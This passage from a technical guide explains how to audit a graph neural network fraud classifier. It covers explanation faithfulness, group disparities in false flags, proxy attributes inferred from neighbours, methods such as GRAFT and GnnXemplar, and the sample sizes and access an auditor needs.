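The middle row is realistic for many organisations. Twenty reviewers would each decide about 150 cases, which takes about 13 hours at five minutes per case. If each reviewer also decided 15 cases with faulty explanations, that would add 300 decisions. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but explanations may help some reviewers and hinder others, as they did at Snapchat. A short pilot can show how much reviewers differ and how widely costs vary, so that the team can adjust the numbers. Adding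 reviewers is better than giving each reviewer more cases. A team with only three reviewers can still run the trial, but the results may not apply to anyone it hires later.

The team should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. Otherwise it may treat a statistically non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. For instance, when the AI was right in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, the gap between 86.7% and 82.0% was not statistically significant, but a separate test couldn't confirm that the two kinds of help were equivalent to within five percentage points.

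If arm 3 does no better than arm 2, the marketplace can show reviewers the plain list and drop the explainer. If arm 4 does as well as arm 3, the benefit doesn't come from the links the explainer selects, and reviewers may simply be paying closer attention. If sound explanations improve reviewers' decisions but faulty ones make those decisions much worse, the marketplace has to find out how often its explainer fails before it can tell whether the explanations do more good than harm.

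## Auditing the classifier across many flags

Reviewers who decide every case well can still miss a fault in the classifier, because they see one flag at a time. An auditor looks for patterns across many flags and also examines accounts the classifier did not flag.

### Correct reasons and unfair results

Suppose the marketplace has 20,000 accounts, of which 2,000 belong to migrant workers living in hostels, where residents often log in on shared tablets. The classifier relies mainly on whether an account shares a device with banned accounts. Among both the hostel accounts and the other 18,000, 1% break the rule against returning after a ban.

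| | Hostel residents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Accounts that break the rule | 20 | 180 |
| Rule-breakers with a flag | 16 (80%) | 144 (80%) |
| Honest accounts | 1,980 | 17,820 |
| Honest accounts with a flag | 60 (3.0%) | 38 (0.2%) |
| Correct flags | 16 of 76 (21%) | 144 of 182 (79%) |

Honest hostel residents are about 14 times as likely as other honest users to be flagged. Yet every explanation is faithful, since the account does share a device with a banned account and the flag disappears without that link. Counting the reasons doesn't reveal the disparity either, because they are the same in both groups.

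Overall, 160 of the 258 flags (62%) are correct. The reviewer's form for account A gives this figure, but the right figure for a hostel resident would be 21%. A reviewer who trusts the 62% may confirm too many of the residents' flags, which would make the classifier look more accurate in the marketplace's records than it is.

The classifier treats an association as evidence of guilt, but a shared device is much weaker evidence when many strangers use it. Engineers could add each device's number of users as a feature so that the GNN can distinguish a hostel's tablet from a personal phone.

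### How a protected attribute enters through the neighbours

Removing nationality from the data doesn't stop a GNN from using it. People tend to link to others like themselves, so the features of an account's neighbours can reveal what the account's own data leaves out. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, points out that auditing features alone can't detect this. According to *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026), repeated rounds of message passing can strengthen the effect.

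For example, a language setting might be on for 60% of accounts in one group and 30% in another group of equal size. Guessing an account's group from its own setting is right 65% of the time. If each account has 25 neighbours, 90% of them from its own group, guessing from the number of neighbours with the setting on is more reliable, at about 89%.

A common test for bias is to change the protected attribute and see whether the score changes. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) applies it to GNNs by copying the transaction graph and flipping the attribute for the relevant nodes, with everything else unchanged. If nationality isn't an input, flipping it can't change the score, so a classifier that infers nationality from neighbours' language settings would pass. To catch this, the auditor also has to change those settings and run the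 classifier again.

An auditor should look at each group's false positive rate as well as the gap between groups. The classifier flags 3.8% of hostel residents and 1.0% of other users. The marketplace could equalise these rates by flagging another 502 honest users outside the hostels, but this would not help any resident. *FairGSE* (2025) similarly reports that, on a graph of credit defaulters, existing GNNs designed to be fair reduced the gaps between groups but had extremely high false positive rates.

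### Finding the links behind a group difference

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, look for the links that push two groups' scores apart. They first measure the distance D between the groups' distributions of scores. The bias of node i is

B(i) = D − (the smallest distance possible by changing only node i's score)

Suppose one group has risk scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the other has 0.3 and 0.9. Pairing the scores in order gives differences of 0.1 and 0.5, so the average distance is 0.3. If the account with 0.9 had scored 0.4, the average distance would be 0.05, the lowest possible by changing only that account's score. The account's bias is the reduction from 0.3 to 0.05, which is 0.25.

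The method then searches the account's receptive field for two sets of links. One set increases the distance between the groups when the classifier receives only those links, and the other reduces it. Training also favours small sets that differ from each other and preserve the original prediction. The researchers tested the method on 50 randomly chosen nodes, using two credit graphs and one graph on reoffending. The links it selected as sources of bias increased the distance 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as those from the best of four adapted explainers.

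A high bias value doesn't make a flag wrong. The account with a score of 0.9 may belong to a fraudster, and its links may be good evidence. But if one type of link, such as links to shared tablets, keeps appearing in one group's bias explanations, the auditor knows to investigate that type of link.

### Listing the features a model relies on

Some methods describe a whole class of predictions, such as all accounts that the model considers risky. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, present one that works in four steps:

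1. Pick the most typical node in the class, then keep adding the node least like those already chosen, until there are ten.
2. Set each chosen node's features to zero and raise them to their real values in 50 steps, measuring how strongly the score responds to each feature. A feature's importance is its value times its average response. This calculation is called Integrated Gradients.
3. Drop the plus and minus signs, average the importance over the ten nodes and rank the features.
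4. Give the top 15 features to a language model, which writes a short rule and revises it once.

For research papers on reinforcement learning, the resulting rule includes the words "reward", "policy" and "agent". Step 3 drops the signs, so a feature that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

To test whether GRAFT can expose a fault, Sahoo and Mishra planted a meaningless feature in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of the others, then trained a new GNN. GRAFT ranked the planted feature among the top three in all 11 tests, and first in nine. This was a fairly easy test because, as they acknowledge, counting the most common features in the class would also have found it, although a count can't show that the model uses the feature.

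They also compared four types of GNN by measuring what share of a class's top 20 features at least three of them had in common. The share averaged 0.53 (between ten and eleven features) on Texas, a graph of 183 web pages, but 0.04 (less than one feature) on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another. Low agreement doesn't prove GRAFT wrong, though, since the models may really use different features or rely mostly on links.

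Even retraining the same type of GNN can change the list. In the least stable case on CiteSeer, a citation network, two runs shared only about four of their top 20 features. Stable lists can also mislead. One type of GNN produced the same list on the Squirrel dataset in every run, but hiding the listed features didn't reduce its accuracy, so the model hardly needed them.

A more basic limitation is that GRAFT's formula varies only a node's own features, while the bans that raised account A's score are features of accounts B and C. Sahoo and Mishra suggest combining GRAFT with a method that describes the surrounding graph.

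People rated 34 of GRAFT's rules highly, with average accuracy ratings between 4.38 and 4.79 out of 5 on the five datasets. They saw the class name, its top five features and the rule, but could not check what the model did. The dataset with the highest average accuracy rating had features named only by index number. Over 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, and agreement between raters was close to chance. The study included no deliberately wrong rules, so it is weak evidence that people could recognise a wrong rule.

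A model can depend on a feature even when the average of the feature's absolute Shapley values over many cases is low. Auditors often dismiss such features. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature the model depends on can even have a value of zero in every real case. This can happen because the calculation also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, and the output there can cancel out the feature's effect. Shuffling each column of the data separately before the calculation solves the problem. The proof covers tables of features but not the links in a graph.

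### Testing a rule for a whole class

The GnnXemplar method, by Armgaan and colleagues, produces rules that a program can run on every account. It chooses typical nodes that together represent as much of the class as possible. For each node, a language model writes a short program that returns true or false, then revises the program after receiving a list of the cases it got wrong. The rule for the class is true if any of these programs returns true. In the paper's example for fraud, an account meets the rule if its average transaction is below $100, it makes more than ten transactions a week, and most of its neighbours transact at a different rate.

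On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the GNN on 78% to 93% of nodes. Such figures can be misleading when flags are rare, because a rule that never flagged anyone would agree with the marketplace's classifier on 98.7% of accounts. An auditor should check what share of the classifier's flags the rule reproduces, and what share of the accounts the rule selects were flagged by the classifier.

Armgaan and colleagues found a fault in a GNN by investigating a rule that seemed wrong. In a network of active and inactive users, inactive users mostly have links to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described neighbours who were also inactive. The predictions showed that the GNN had classified those neighbours as inactive too. The rule was therefore faithful to the model, which had learned the wrong pattern, probably because most users were active and tended to have links to each other.

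The language model receives the GNN's own predictions for the neighbours, so a rule such as "most neighbours are risky" may explain one flag by other flags. An auditor should replace those predictions with confirmed outcomes and check whether the rule still holds.

### What decisions and explanations alone can establish

An outside auditor may receive only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such an auditor can verify. In its framework, an explanation consists of a region of similar cases and a simple rule for the decisions within it, such as "the classifier flags accounts less than a month old that share a device with a banned account". The auditor finds other sampled cases in the region and counts how often the rule disagrees with the classifier's decision, in order to estimate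 the share of explanations whose rules are wrong too often.

The auditor therefore needs several cases from the same region. If every explanation covers at least a share λ of the data, the necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The arithmetic shows why:

| Share of cases that an explanation covers | Expected cases in its region, from a sample of 10,000 | Sample needed to expect 100 such cases |
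|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 100 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the sample is too small, any auditing method will fail at least a third of the time on some classifier and set of explanations. A particular audit may be easier than this worst case, but an auditor who distrusts a company can't count on that.

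An explanation can cover very few cases when there are many features. In one constructed dataset, the points lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. With 20 features, a simple linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region it applies to or covers at most about one case in 1.2 billion.

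Their framework doesn't cover graphs or Shapley values, but subgraph explanations have a similar problem. "Account A shares a card with B and a device with C" describes one account, so no other account can contradict it. If the company restates it as a rule about all accounts with such links, the auditor can test it. An unflagged account with those links would disprove a rule that allows no exceptions.

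Passing the test is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A rule about shared devices could correctly predict every flag in the hostel example without revealing that most of the residents' flags are wrong. To discover that, the auditor needs each account's group and true outcome, but doesn't need explanations.

### What access to the model adds

An auditor who can run the classifier doesn't have to wait for rare cases to occur. They can create 100 variants of account A, with different devices, neighbours and language settings, and compare the scores. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider greater access the only way to make progress, but don't specify what kind of access an auditor needs.

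Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the amount of access, data and compute an audit needs depends on the task. They trained neural networks to audit small classifiers with five inputs. When the networks estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, the number of queries mattered most. Increasing the queries per estimate from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough, while seeing the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

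Access to those calculations mattered more for detecting dishonest answers. In this test, a company sometimes returned the classifier's answer for a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Seeing the raw score and all internal layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 on average, so detection was still far from reliable. These classifiers weren't GNNs, but the results suggest that an auditor of a marketplace should ask to run many queries to measure group differences, and ask for internal values if the company might be giving dishonest answers.

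### An audit routine

The auditor should choose the groups and error measures before looking at any results, then draw four samples:

| Accounts to sample | Number | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a flag | 100 from each group, or all if there are fewer | How often flags are wrong |
| Unflagged accounts with the same evidence as flagged ones | 100 from each group | Whether the stated reason applies equally to everyone |
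| Unflagged accounts just below the threshold | 100 from each group | Which small differences decide the outcome |
| Other unflagged accounts, chosen at random | 500 | Breaches that the classifier doesn't look for |

With a random sample of 100 flags, the estimated share of correct flags has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. A random sample of unflagged accounts can't measure missed breaches precisely when they are rare. The marketplace's classifier misses 40 rule-breakers among 19,742 unflagged accounts, so a sample of 500 would contain about one. Complaints and full investigations can reveal more missed breaches.

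1. **Establish the outcomes.** Investigators who haven't seen the score or the explanation decide whether each account broke the policy.
2. **Record each case.** The file should contain the group, score, threshold, model version, saved neighbourhood, explanation, results of the deletion tests, reviewer's decision and true outcome.
3. **Compare the errors.** For each group, the auditor calculates the share of honest accounts with a flag, the share of flags that are correct, and the share of known breaches that the classifier caught. Because the samples overrepresent some accounts, these calculations have to weight each case by how many accounts it stands for. The auditor also checks how often reviewers confirmed wrong flags.
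4. **Compare the explanations.** The auditor counts the reasons in each group and the explanations that pass the faithfulness tests. If 90% pass in one group and 70% in the other, the gap is 0.20, a measure that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls ratio-based explanation fairness.
5. **Test suspected causes.** Engineers change one thing at a time, such as the neighbours' language settings or the number of users on a device, and run the classifier again.
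6. **Plant a known fault.** Engineers train a copy of the classifier on data in which a meaningless feature of the neighbours predicts the label. They first confirm that the copy uses the feature, then check whether the explanations reveal it.

The auditor should stop relying on the explanations if they miss the planted fault, if they often fail the faithfulness tests in any group, or if the evidence they leave out changes many decisions. The same applies if nobody outside the company can rerun the classifier and each explanation covers too few cases to check.

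The auditor can use the error rates even without reliable explanations. Honest hostel residents are 14 times as likely to be flagged as other honest users, which is reason enough for the marketplace to stop suspending residents over a shared device alone, even before engineers find the cause.
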